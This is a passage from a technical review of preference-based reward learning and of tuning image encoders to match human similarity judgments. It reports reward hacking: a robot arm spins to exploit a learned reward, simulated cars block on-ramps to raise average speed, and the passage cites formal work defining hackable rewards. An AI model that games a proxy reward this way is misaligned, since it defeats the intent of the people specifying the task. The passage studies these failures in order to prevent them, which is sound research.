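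Most of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it becomes a problem when engineers move the reward to a new one. Skalse and colleagues note that nothing can be guaranteed if the new environment contains very different situations, and that the reward will then depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rewards over others that fit equally well. For rewards inferred from demonstrations, they prove that a smaller change is enough to remove the guarantee. Wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment, the demonstrations are compatible with any expected reward. This theorem does not cover comparisons, and it assumes that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to.

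Real feedback is finite and leaves much more of the reward undetermined. A linear reward on a 512-coordinate embedding has 512 weights. One hundred comparisons constrain at most 100 combinations of them, so the weights can change in at least 412 independent directions without altering the predicted probability of any recorded choice.

Something other than the data must then decide between these rewards, and that is largely the encoder. The choice of encoder therefore matters, but this doesn't show that human agreement is the right way to choose it. Another option is to collect more feedback. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on earlier work in which robots detect which features their training data leave unsettled, and proposes aiming preference questions at those features. This method needs a list of candidate features but no similarity judgments.

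### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Tien and colleagues show what can happen when a learned reward relies on something that accompanied good behaviour in training but did not make it good, a problem they call causal confusion. For each of three simulated tasks, they took an expert policy and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. A program then used the true reward to compare every pair among 324 runs, which gave 52,326 preferences. The researchers fitted a neural network to these preferences and trained a new policy on the reward it learned.

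| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy above the policy trained on the true reward. The search for a high-scoring policy had therefore worked, and the problem was the reward. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training runs, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in those runs.

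Higher validation accuracy did not reliably produce better policies. When the preferences contained errors, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. A larger network learned a reward that was closer to the true one on the training runs but further from it in the states the trained policy visited.

These experiments used hand-designed state features and simulated preferences, and did not measure human agreement. One partial exception was a simulated running task in which the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. With 7,140 or more preferences, the learned reward was roughly right. Causal confusion is therefore not inevitable, and seems less likely when the inputs directly include what the reward depends on.

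Rewards for language models can have the same problem and still get normal test scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, trained rewards on answers whose truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to varying degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was reversed, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. At a correlation of 0.6, close to that of the full dataset, the two accuracies were 67.8% and 59.7%.

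Evidence from real robots points to gaps in the data. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three robot reward models with the scores that human evaluators gave to recorded runs. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot hit a bowl it had been told to avoid while lifting a lid, but the predicted rewards kept rising.

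Tian, Wu and Bajcsy blame training data that consist mostly of successful behaviour. One of the three models uses GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, to judge the video, and showing GPT-5 examples of real failures improved its agreement with the evaluators. The researchers therefore improved a reward without changing its encoder, though they did not test whether a different encoder would also help.

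### One overrated behaviour in a thousand

A reward can be accurate for almost every behaviour and still fail badly. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 behaviours. The learned reward is exactly right for 999 of them, whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining behaviour is the worst, with a true value of 0, but the learned reward gives it the highest score, 1.01.

The reward misranks only the 999 pairs of behaviours that include the overrated one, out of 499,500, so its accuracy is 99.8%. Testing the encoder's agreement with people would be no more likely to expose the problem, because any one item appears in only 0.3% of the possible sets of three.

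An optimizer doesn't sample pairs at random, though. It looks for the highest score. Suppose it draws behaviours at random and keeps the one with the highest learned reward:

| Behaviours tried | Chance of ending up with the worst one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Errors where the reward underrates a good behaviour matter much less, because the optimizer would pick another that was nearly as good.

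Conversely, a reward that puts the truly best behaviour on top and reverses the order of the other 999 ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but an optimizer that follows it still finds the best behaviour. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward can improve a language model far more slowly than a very inaccurate one. This happens when the accurate reward gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the language model is likely to produce, which leaves little signal for training. Their lower bound on training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance in those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies the bound by ten. The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward, so the same reward can suit one language model and not another.

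### Low error and high regret

Regret is the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. The theorem by Fluri and colleagues described earlier shows that a policy trained on a reward with a small test error can still have high regret.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) find that more accurate reward weights do not guarantee a better policy, even under conditions that favour the encoder. They assume that its features are fixed, that the true reward is a linear function of them, and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The encoder therefore contains all the information needed to compute the reward. As the number of comparisons n grows, the error in the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Yet in some cases, a policy that always takes the highest-scoring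 option still has an expected regret of at least 0.1.

The fit measures error only along the directions in which the compared options differ. An option that people rarely compared can therefore have a badly wrong score with little effect on this error, and the policy will choose it if the score is too high. A pessimistic policy uses the same encoder but marks down options the data cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues prove that it approaches the best policy as comparisons accumulate, provided the data cover the options well enough.

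Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how the danger grows as a policy moves away from familiar behaviour. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, on which the learned and true rewards have a correlation of r. For any new policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (learned gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The term χ² measures how much more often the new policy visits particular situations and actions than the base policy does.

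If the base policy in the count above picks all 1,000 behaviours equally often, the correlation r is about 0.994. A new policy that always picks the overrated behaviour has a χ² of 999 and a learned gain of about 1.76. The formula then allows a true loss of up to 1.73 standard deviations, and the actual loss is almost exactly that large.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested five simulated settings in which the learned or hand-written reward correlated with the true one on the base policy. In every setting, optimizing without a restraint led to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. Adding a χ² penalty, with its strength tuned for each setting, raised the true reward above the base policy's in all five. Tien and colleagues tried a different penalty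 for leaving the training distribution, and it made performance worse.

The formula also gives some support to the case for better encoders. The factor √(1 − r²) falls from 0.44 at r = 0.9 to 0.14 at r = 0.99. If a better encoder raised the correlation that much, the policy could move about three times as far from the base policy, measured by √χ², for the same penalty. But r is the reward's correlation with the true reward, and nobody can infer it from how well the encoder matches similarity judgments.

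A guarantee that holds however far the policy moves is much harder to get. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a learned reward unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward. If policies may choose actions at random in any proportions, only trivial cases meet this condition, such as a constant reward or one that matches the true reward up to scale. *STARC* (2023) defines a distance between two rewards that is small if and only if they rank policies similarly. A small distance would provide the guarantee, but computing it requires the true reward.

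### The reply: fewer wrong rewards that fit

Supporters of human-aligned encoders can accept all these theorems and still reasonably argue that fewer wrong rewards will fit the feedback if the encoder drops features irrelevant to what people want.

Suppose the training runs contain one feature that people care about and ten accidental ones. All eleven are present in every chosen run and absent from every rejected one, and the encoder gives them equal scale, so the fitted reward weights them equally. On new pairs of runs that differ on all eleven features, where each accidental feature is equally likely to appear in either run, the reward ranks 62% of pairs correctly. If the encoder drops eight of the accidental features, a reward fitted to the same feedback ranks 75% correctly, and if it drops all ten, 100%.

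Some of the sceptics' own experiments support this. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs from the reaching task, performance improved drastically. In the scratching task, it helped to add an input that recorded whether the robot had successfully scratched, which is a concept a person would use. More data and a larger network did not help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a language reward so that its internal representation would not reveal which kind of user had written the prompt, and this improved accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of prompt and user.

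The reply establishes that feedback alone often can't determine the reward and that a suitable encoder can supply some of what is missing, but not that agreement with people identifies such an encoder. In these experiments, the researchers knew which information to remove or add, and none of the experiments used similarity judgments. Agreement could replace that knowledge only if people ignore the same things when they judge similarity as when they state a preference, and the evidence on materials suggests that they sometimes don't.

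Dropping features also has risks. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward in a version of the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. In the main feeding experiment, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the error came from how the reward used a relevant one, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

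A smaller set of wrong rewards does not guarantee a right one either. In the eleven-feature example, the two remaining accidental features still outweigh the intended one whenever both oppose it. When the type of prompt and the user's goal always coincided in training, all of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models, including the one with the cleaned representation, scored below 55% on pairs where the two did not coincide.

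### Where the views part

Both sides can agree that encoders influence rewards and that feedback is often ambiguous. They disagree about three things:

1. Whether agreement itself does the work. Supporters expect an encoder to yield better rewards when its similarities become more human, even if a linear probe could extract the same task information before and after. On the rival view, agreement is a by-product of good training data or of features that happen to suit the task, and adds nothing once those are equal.
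2. Whether gains on image tasks reach rewards. A few-shot label names the class to learn, and the test images usually come from the same collection. A preference doesn't come with its reason, and the reward has to rank behaviours that may look quite unlike the ones people compared. Supporters think the same human-like structure helps with both, while sceptics expect the benefit to depend on whether it includes the few distinctions the reward needs.
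3. Whether gains in rewards reach behaviour. Supporters expect a more accurate reward to train a better policy. Sceptics reply that average accuracy says little about the few behaviours an optimizer will seek out, and that restraint on the policy or examples of bad behaviour may matter more than the encoder.

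## What happens when encoders are trained to match human judgments

Tuning experiments can test the effect of human agreement more directly than the 491-model study did, because researchers test the same pretrained encoder before and after training it to match people's similarity judgments.

Training encoders to match human judgments sometimes improves their performance and sometimes worsens it, even with the same encoder and the same judgments. The outcome depends largely on how far the tuning can move the encoder from its starting point, and on whether people judged the kind of difference that matters for the test. The tests were image tasks such as classification, counting and retrieval, and none involved a reward.

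### Reweighting a frozen encoder

The least invasive method freezes the encoder and applies a linear map to its output h(x), giving the new embedding W · h(x) + b. Peterson and colleagues (*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*) fitted a simple version, with one weight per feature, to predict how similar people would find two photographs. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*) let W be a full matrix and asked whether the new embedding was also better for other tasks.

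Their judgments came from THINGS, the same 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects that Mahner and colleagues summarized. Picking the odd one out marks the other two objects as the most similar pair. If S_ij is the similarity between the new embeddings of objects i and j, the probability that a and b are the most similar pair is

p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

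Training adjusts W and b to make people's pairs as probable as possible. If the only restraint is a penalty on large entries in W, the result is what the researchers call the naive transform. Their preferred version, gLocal, minimizes

(1 − α) · L_global + α · L_local + λ · ‖W − cI‖²

L_global is the average of −log p over people's choices. L_local grows when the map changes which ImageNet photographs lie close to one another. In the last term, I is the identity matrix and c is the average of W's diagonal entries, so the penalty is zero if W only rescales the embedding. The researchers chose α and λ to maximize agreement with held-out judgments, not performance on the later tasks.

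The few-shot column below gives the average accuracy of a linear classifier trained on five images per class. The anomaly detector flags a new image if it lies far from its five nearest neighbours among images of one chosen class. The anomaly-detection column gives the chance, in per cent, that the detector rates an image from another class as more anomalous than a new image from the chosen class.

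| Encoder | Map | Odd-one-out agreement | Few-shot accuracy | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | none | 52.8 | 53.1 | 89.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | naive | 59.9 | 41.2 | 90.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | gLocal | 59.9 | 55.0 | 91.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L (OpenAI data) | none | 46.7 | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L (OpenAI data) | naive | 60.1 | 47.6 | 92.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L (OpenAI data) | gLocal | 60.1 | 69.9 | 95.2 |
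| CLIP ViT-L (LAION-2B data) | none | 47.5 | 71.1 | 94.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L (LAION-2B data) | naive | 60.5 | 50.7 | 93.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L (LAION-2B data) | gLocal | 60.4 | 72.3 | 96.7 |

The naive map and gLocal raise agreement with human judgments on THINGS by almost exactly the same amount, and they also score close to each other on three other sets of human judgments. But the naive map lowers few-shot accuracy by 12 to 20 points, while gLocal raises it by 1 to 2. This result fits poorly with the channel argument of Sucholutsky and Griffiths, which assigns the same minimum number of examples to two encoders with equal triplet agreement.

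Both maps change the scale of each direction in the embedding but add no information. Every linear classifier on W · h(x) + b has an exact equivalent on h(x), so with unlimited labels the original embedding would do at least as well. With few labels, a classifier relies less on directions that the map has shrunk, as with colour in the grouping example. The naive transform appears to shrink much of what people ignored when they compared random objects. With the OpenAI-trained ViT-L, an image's nearest neighbour stayed the same only 12% of the time under the naive transform, compared with 76% under gLocal.

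Most of the protection comes from the penalty on W. A version without L_local kept 74% of nearest neighbours and did about as well on the later tasks as the version with it.

gLocal's few-shot gain is therefore good evidence that a more human arrangement can help even when the available information stays the same, as supporters of human-aligned encoders expect. But the gain is small on average and uneven. THINGS triplets contain random objects, so people choose mostly by broad category, and the largest gains came on tests of broad category. One of these, Entity-13, sorts ImageNet classes into 13 groups, trains the classifier on some members of each group and tests it on others. Accuracy there rose from 65.3% to 71.9% for the OpenAI-trained ViT-L. On photographs of textures it rose by less than half a point, and for the ViT-L encoders trained on LAION data it fell by about one point.

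gLocal mostly worsened the few-shot results of encoders trained only to classify ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four such encoders on six datasets. gLocal lowered 18 of the 24 results, by as much as 7 points, and improved the other 6, all on the two datasets built from broad ImageNet groups. For the CLIP encoders, it improved 20 of 24. The researchers suggest that gLocal works only if the encoder already captures the concepts people use, and that ImageNet training may not be enough for this.

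### AligNet

A linear map can only rearrange what the encoder already represents. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead retrained whole encoders with a method called AligNet (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, 2024). The paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025; Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, *When AI “thinks” like us*).

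Retraining millions of weights on photographs of only 1,854 objects would invite overfitting, so the researchers first built a teacher that could label more images:

1. They fitted a linear map to SigLIP-So400m, a large encoder trained on images and captions, much as in gLocal. In place of people's single choices, they used probabilities from a statistical model of those choices, so the teacher also learned which triplets people find hard. Its odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of about 66.7%.
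2. They grouped the 1.28 million ImageNet training images into clusters by their position in the teacher's embedding. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. Random triplets would nearly always have contained images from three different classes.
3. They trained each student encoder to give the same probabilities as the teacher for which pair in a triplet is most similar.

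The last step is called distillation. It minimizes

KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The second penalizes changes from the student's pretrained weights θ₀, so it has the same purpose as the penalty on W in gLocal.

Every student's agreement with human judgments rose after tuning. For a large ImageNet classifier, agreement on THINGS rose from 34.8%, barely better than guessing, to 60.8%. In new judgments collected from 473 people, the tuned students matched the majority choice 66% to 69% of the time on triplets from three different categories, while a single participant matched the rest of the group 62% of the time. On older similarity ratings within single categories, agreement rose for animals and automobiles but not clearly for fruits, furniture or vegetables, perhaps because THINGS has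 fewer concepts of those kinds.

Performance on other tasks improved too. With one labelled image per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases across ten datasets. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, became 2.7 times as accurate at distinguishing pet breeds. Every student improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which, like Entity-13, train a classifier on some members of a group and test it on others. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose for every student, by up to 9.5 points.

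The BREEDS gains are harder to interpret because those benchmarks consist of ImageNet images. AligNet's triplets came from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the tuned encoder had already seen the classes that were new to the classifier, and the teacher had placed them near related classes. But extra exposure can't fully explain the gains, because the student that gained most was an ImageNet classifier, which had trained on those images before the AligNet tuning.

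### Tuning on the NIGHTS triplets

gLocal and AligNet rely on judgments of how alike different objects are. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, instead used judgments of how alike images with roughly the same content look. The judgments come from the NIGHTS dataset, which has about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. Each triplet has a reference image and two variations on it, and people chose the variation that looked more like the reference. The images in a triplet vary in pose, layout, shape, colour or the number of objects. The dataset includes only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed.

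With d as cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, the loss for one triplet is

max(0, 0.05 + d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected))

This is a hinge loss. If the chosen image is at distance 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.32, the loss is 0.03 and training pushes the two distances apart. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

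Low-rank adaptation limits how the encoder can change. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns and a rank of 16, as in this study, it trains 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. Unlike gLocal and AligNet, the method does not penalize moving away from the original encoder.

| Task | Results that improved after tuning |
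|---|---|
| Retrieving a matching item of clothing | 18 of 18 |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |
| Segmentation (labelling each part of an image) | 16 of 20 |
| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 |

These counts overstate how much independent evidence there is. The 36 depth results come from testing two encoders in three settings and scoring the same predictions on six measures. The older encoder, DINO, improved on 17 of 18 depth measures and all 10 segmentation measures. DINOv2 improved on 10 of 18 and 6 of 10, only slightly more than the half expected by chance. Sundaram and colleagues point out that some of the test datasets were already in DINOv2's original training data, so tuning it on other images may have weakened its fit to those datasets.

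The losses in classification are more consistent. Accuracy improved in seven cases, five of them on photographs of house numbers. It fell in 34 of 36 cases on the other six datasets, which include flowers, pets and scenes. DINOv2's accuracy on pets dropped from 95.9% to 89.7%, so its error rate more than doubled. Training on NIGHTS rewards an encoder for treating pictures with the same colours and layout as similar, and pictures of two dog breeds in the same pose can share both.

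The researchers tested all six encoders on counting objects in the same collection of rendered scenes, and two of the results are hard to reconcile. Tuning reduced the error for every encoder when they estimated the number of objects from the images with the nearest embeddings, but it lowered classification accuracy for five of the six when they treated each number as a class. They suggest that accuracy is the wrong measure, since it treats a count that is off by one like a count that is off by five. It's also possible that tuning made nearby embeddings more alike in number but made the exact number harder for a classifier to extract.

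Longer tuning sometimes reduced performance. Clothing retrieval improved quickly, then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the untuned encoder's level. Training used 13,900 triplets in batches of 16, so the decline began just after the first pass through the data.

### Why the same judgments hurt in one study and helped in another

Sundaram and colleagues also tuned encoders on 13,900 triplets from THINGS. The tuned encoders did worse at counting and retrieval, which seems to contradict the AligNet results, since AligNet's teacher also learned from THINGS.

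| Method | Labels | Images | What keeps the encoder near its start | Effect on classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive transform | people's choices | 1,854 | only a penalty on large weights | few-shot accuracy down 12 to 20 points (CLIP) |
| gLocal | people's choices | 1,854, plus ImageNet for L_local | penalties on changing the map and the neighbours | few-shot accuracy up 1 to 2 points (CLIP) |
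| Low-rank tuning on THINGS | people's choices | at most 1,854 | only the low rank | accuracy down (DINO) |
| AligNet | a teacher's probabilities | 1.28 million | a penalty on changing the weights | one-shot accuracy up in 32 of 40 cases |

The choice of tasks can explain at most part of the difference between these results. AligNet's main tests were classification, where broad categories should help, while Sundaram and colleagues concentrated on counting, retrieval and scene layout. But they also tried the THINGS-tuned encoder on several classification datasets, and it did worse than the original encoder there too.

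How closely training keeps an encoder to its original embedding explains more. The naive transform and gLocal use the same judgments, encoders and tests, and differ only in what keeps the new embedding close to the old one. This difference turns a large loss into a small gain. Muttenthaler and colleagues looked at which images became neighbours and found that the naive transform seemed to discard everything except what an object is, while gLocal stayed sensitive to pose, colour and number. These are the properties that vary in NIGHTS, and a counting test depends on number. An encoder tuned on THINGS without being kept close to its original embedding would therefore probably lose the ability to count.

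The labels may also matter. Even a perfect predictor would match only about 67% of people's choices on THINGS, so a method that treats each choice as correct has to fit a lot of disagreement. AligNet avoids this by using probabilities. NIGHTS avoids it by leaving out disputed triplets, which may be one reason low-rank tuning worked there without a penalty. AligNet also used several hundred times as many images. Because it changed the labels, the images and the restraint together, we can't tell from its success how much each contributed.

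### Whether human labels made the difference

Any extra training might improve an encoder, regardless of who supplied the labels. Each of the three projects included a control for this, but none of the controls fully isolates the effect of the human judgments.

As a control for gLocal, the researchers kept the THINGS triplets but replaced each person's odd one out with one of the other two objects, chosen at random. The resulting map left CLIP slightly worse than before and well below gLocal, which rules out the photographs and the fitting procedure as the source of the gain. But this control is easy to beat because its labels are wrong by design, and no embedding can satisfy many of them by a wide margin, for the same geometric reason that human triplets are hard to reverse. In some cases the map barely changed the embedding. Sensible labels from another source would be a tougher test. Since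 people sort THINGS mostly by broad category, a standard hierarchy of categories might have worked as well as the human judgments.

Sundaram and colleagues compared NIGHTS with equal numbers of triplets from three other sources: THINGS, BAPPS, in which people judged small distortions such as blur, and ImageNet, where images from the same class counted as the similar pair. Training on BAPPS or ImageNet had little effect on counting or retrieval. The ImageNet triplets are the closest thing to a non-human control because they need no similarity judgments. But pretrained encoders already separate ImageNet classes well, and the hinge loss ignores triplets whose similar and dissimilar pairs are already far enough apart, so the encoders may have had little left to learn.

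These comparisons changed the images as well as the labels. Many NIGHTS triplets vary the number of objects, so they could be useful for counting regardless of who labels them. Sundaram and colleagues partly address this with SynCLR, an encoder that had already been trained on generated images and still improved. Exposure to generated images in general is therefore an unlikely explanation, but exposure to these particular variations could still explain the improvement. The researchers did not train on the NIGHTS images with shuffled labels.

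AligNet's control is the best designed of the three. It distills the same teacher into the same students without first fitting the teacher to human judgments, so the labels come from an ordinary encoder. The table gives each student's odd-one-out agreement on THINGS, in per cent.

| Student | Before tuning | Teacher without human judgments | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier (ViT-B) | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
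| ImageNet classifier (ViT-L) | 34.8 | 49.3 | 60.8 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |

A teacher with no human judgments produced about half of the increase for the two classifiers and none of it for DINOv2. On ratings of images within a single category, such as different animals, it produced at least 87% of the increase for all three ImageNet classifiers in the study. A strong encoder trained on images and captions can evidently pass on much human-like structure by itself, and the judgments from THINGS mainly add the relations between broad categories.

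AligNet's main results, the 32 of 40 cases and the gains on BREEDS and ImageNet-A, compare a tuned student with an untuned one, so they include whatever the student learned from SigLIP. gLocal does not learn from a second encoder, so its average few-shot gain of 1 to 2 points is a better guide to what the judgments contribute alone. That gain may underestimate their contribution, since gLocal uses a linear map, which can do less than retraining.

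### Matching the judgments to the task

Training encoders on judgments about which objects belong together helped most with recognizing broad categories, recognizing unfamiliar members of those categories, and detecting objects of the wrong kind. Training on judgments about which variation of a scene looks closer to the original helped with counting and with finding the same item again, but hurt recognition of fine categories. Training on judgments about distortions did little for any of these tasks.

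*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) directly compared two of these tuning methods, using existing electrical brain recordings from ten people who had seen each picture for a tenth of a second. The researchers trained a network to map each recording to a frozen encoder's embedding of the picture, then used it to pick the right picture from 200 new ones. NIGHTS tuning raised accuracy from 28.6% to 42.5% with CLIP and from 20.6% to 41.9% with DINOv2. Encoders with the gLocal map did about as well as the originals. The researchers think such a brief glimpse conveys mostly shape, orientation and colour, which NIGHTS covers better than THINGS does.

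When Rajabi and colleagues tested the network on people whose recordings it had not trained on, the gains from human alignment were much smaller for most encoders, but not all. DINOv2 rose from 9.3% to 10.2%, and DINO barely changed, from 11.4% to 11.5%. CLIP rose from 7.9% to 11.4%, nearly the same proportional gain as before.

It may also matter when an encoder is trained on human judgments. *Beginning With You* (Hu, Wang and Zhao, 2025) trained CLIP's image encoder on NIGHTS first and then on 15 million captioned images. It reports better performance across 29 classification benchmarks without further tuning, whereas tuning on NIGHTS after pretraining mostly hurt classification. Later training can presumably restore the fine distinctions that NIGHTS ignores. However, the encoder first made 32 passes through NIGHTS, and as many passes through any other set of images might also have helped,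 so the result is weaker evidence about human labels than about when to use them.

For a reward, the kind of human judgment an encoder matches could matter more than its overall level of agreement with people. Position and orientation would be more useful than object categories for telling apart two attempts to pour nuts from a cup. NIGHTS tuning made both position and orientation easier to classify in simple drawn shapes for all six encoders. DINOv2's accuracy at locating a shape rose from 59.7% to 79.2%. But accuracy at judging distance in photographs taken from a moving car fell for five of the six encoders.

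The effect of tuning could also depend on how a reward uses the encoder. NIGHTS tuning helped most reliably on the retrieval and counting tests, which use distances between embeddings, as a visual reward function does. The same tuning often hurt classification, and a linear reward fitted to preferences is more like a classifier.

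## Preference-based rewards built on features shaped by people

The second point in dispute is whether gains on image tasks carry over to rewards. None of the tuning experiments involved a reward, so they can't settle this. Robotics researchers have come closer to settling it. They used human feedback to shape an encoder, learned a reward on top of it, and then tested the reward with a different person, robot or arrangement of objects. Rewards built this way usually did better than the alternatives. But in most of these studies, the feedback that shaped the encoder depended on the same things as the reward, so the results provide little evidence about human agreement measured on its own.

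### Asking which two runs are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, make the most direct use of similarity judgments. A person watches three runs of a robot arm carrying a cup and picks the two most alike. Two runs that look quite different may count as alike because both stay close to the table and far from a laptop. If a and b are the two similar runs and c is the odd one out, the loss is

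max(0, d(a, b) − d(a, c) + margin) + max(0, d(b, a) − d(b, c) + margin)

where d is the squared distance between embeddings. This is the same kind of hinge loss as in the NIGHTS tuning, applied twice because neither a nor b is a natural reference. The researchers then freeze the encoder and fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each person's preferences.

Similarity questions can reveal features that a person's preferences don't. Suppose someone cares equally about keeping the cup low and keeping it away from the laptop. One run keeps the cup low but close to the laptop, and another keeps it high but far from the laptop. The person has no preference between them, so an encoder trained only on that person's preferences can place them at the same point. A reward built on that encoder then couldn't rank the two runs for a user who cares only about the laptop. A similarity question separates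 the runs because they differ on both features.

In the ideal case this works for every linear preference. Suppose people judge similarity by straight-line distance in some set of features f. Given enough triplets on a dense enough set of runs, the answers fix those features up to rotation, reflection, shift and scale. The embedding is then h = s·Q·f + b, where Q is a rotation or reflection, and any reward w · f can be rewritten as

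w · f = (1/s) · (Q·w) · h + constant

So any reward that is linear in the person's features is also linear in the embedding, and a simple model on the frozen encoder can learn it.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world and on a simulated seven-joint arm, where each run consists of 2,037 numbers. A program stood in for the person by computing four features of each run, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the gripper, and picking the two runs with the closest values. The true rewards were weighted sums of the same four features.

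The comparison encoders included an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input without human feedback, and a network with random weights. Others learned from the preferences of 1, 10 or 50 simulated people, using the same total number of answers as the similarity method. The test used 20 new rewards and measured how often each learned reward predicted the preferred run in held-out pairs.

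With 1,000 answers to similarity questions, the method produced the most accurate rewards in both settings, and a linear probe recovered the four features more accurately from its embeddings than from the others. With 100 answers, it had no advantage in the arm setting. The random encoder often beat the encoders trained on preferences, perhaps because those encoders had learned features that only happened to accompany preferred behaviour.

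The simulation is close to the ideal case, because the program computed similarity from exactly the features that determined the rewards. If the program had left out tilt, the encoder could have permanently discarded information about it.

Ten real users then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions in a version of the arm task with two features. The resulting encoder predicted those features about twice as well as a random one, and its rewards were more accurate (p = 0.025). The advantage held when the researchers trained the encoder on nine users and fitted a reward for the tenth (p = 0.043). By these statistics, the choice of encoder accounts for about 25% of the variation in accuracy in the first comparison and 21% in the second.

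That is good evidence that features learned from some people's similarity judgments can be used to model another person's preferences. However, the researchers had told the users which two features mattered before asking about similarity, and they concede that this almost engineered the users' representations. They also compared the method only with the random encoder, which had done well in simulation but is a weak substitute for a modern pretrained one.

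Neither experiment tested distribution shift in the robot's surroundings. Each experiment drew its training and test pairs from the same pool of runs, and only the preferences changed.

### From ranked videos to a reward

Tian and colleagues extended the idea to camera images with a method called RAPL (representation-aligned preference-based learning). It spends all the preference feedback on the encoder and computes the reward from distances, so it produces a visual reward function:

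1. A person ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst. The best video becomes the reference, and the middle one counts as more like it than the worst one is.
2. Training adjusts the encoder to make these triplets probable. The formula is Bradley–Terry with negative distances in place of rewards: P = exp(−d(best, middle)) / (exp(−d(best, middle)) + exp(−d(best, worst))).
3. Optimal transport supplies the distance d between two videos. It treats each video as a set of embedded frames of equal weight and finds the cheapest way to match one set to the other.
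4. To score a new run, the method matches its frames to the closest of ten expert videos. Each frame's reward is minus its share of the matching cost.

An example with two frames per video shows how the third and fourth steps work. The table gives the distance between each pair of embedded frames.

| | Expert frame 1 | Expert frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot frame 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Robot frame 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

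Each frame has a weight of one half. Matching first to first and second to second gives an average distance of (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15, while the crossed matching gives 0.75. The method uses the matching with the smaller average, so the robot's frames receive rewards of −0.05 and −0.10. In practice, it solves a slightly smoothed version of this problem, which is faster. The calculation ignores the order of the frames, so a robot that passed through the same scenes backwards would receive the same total reward.

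Whether the reward works as intended therefore depends on the distances. If the encoder mostly represents the position of the arm, a run can match the expert closely by this measure even though the objects end up in the wrong place.

### Results in simulation

In the main test, a simulated Franka arm pushed two objects to a goal region, and the simulated person wanted the objects to move together. The true reward was the negative sum of the farther object's distance to the goal and the distance between the objects. RAPL used 150 triplets to tune only the last layer of an image network pretrained on ImageNet.

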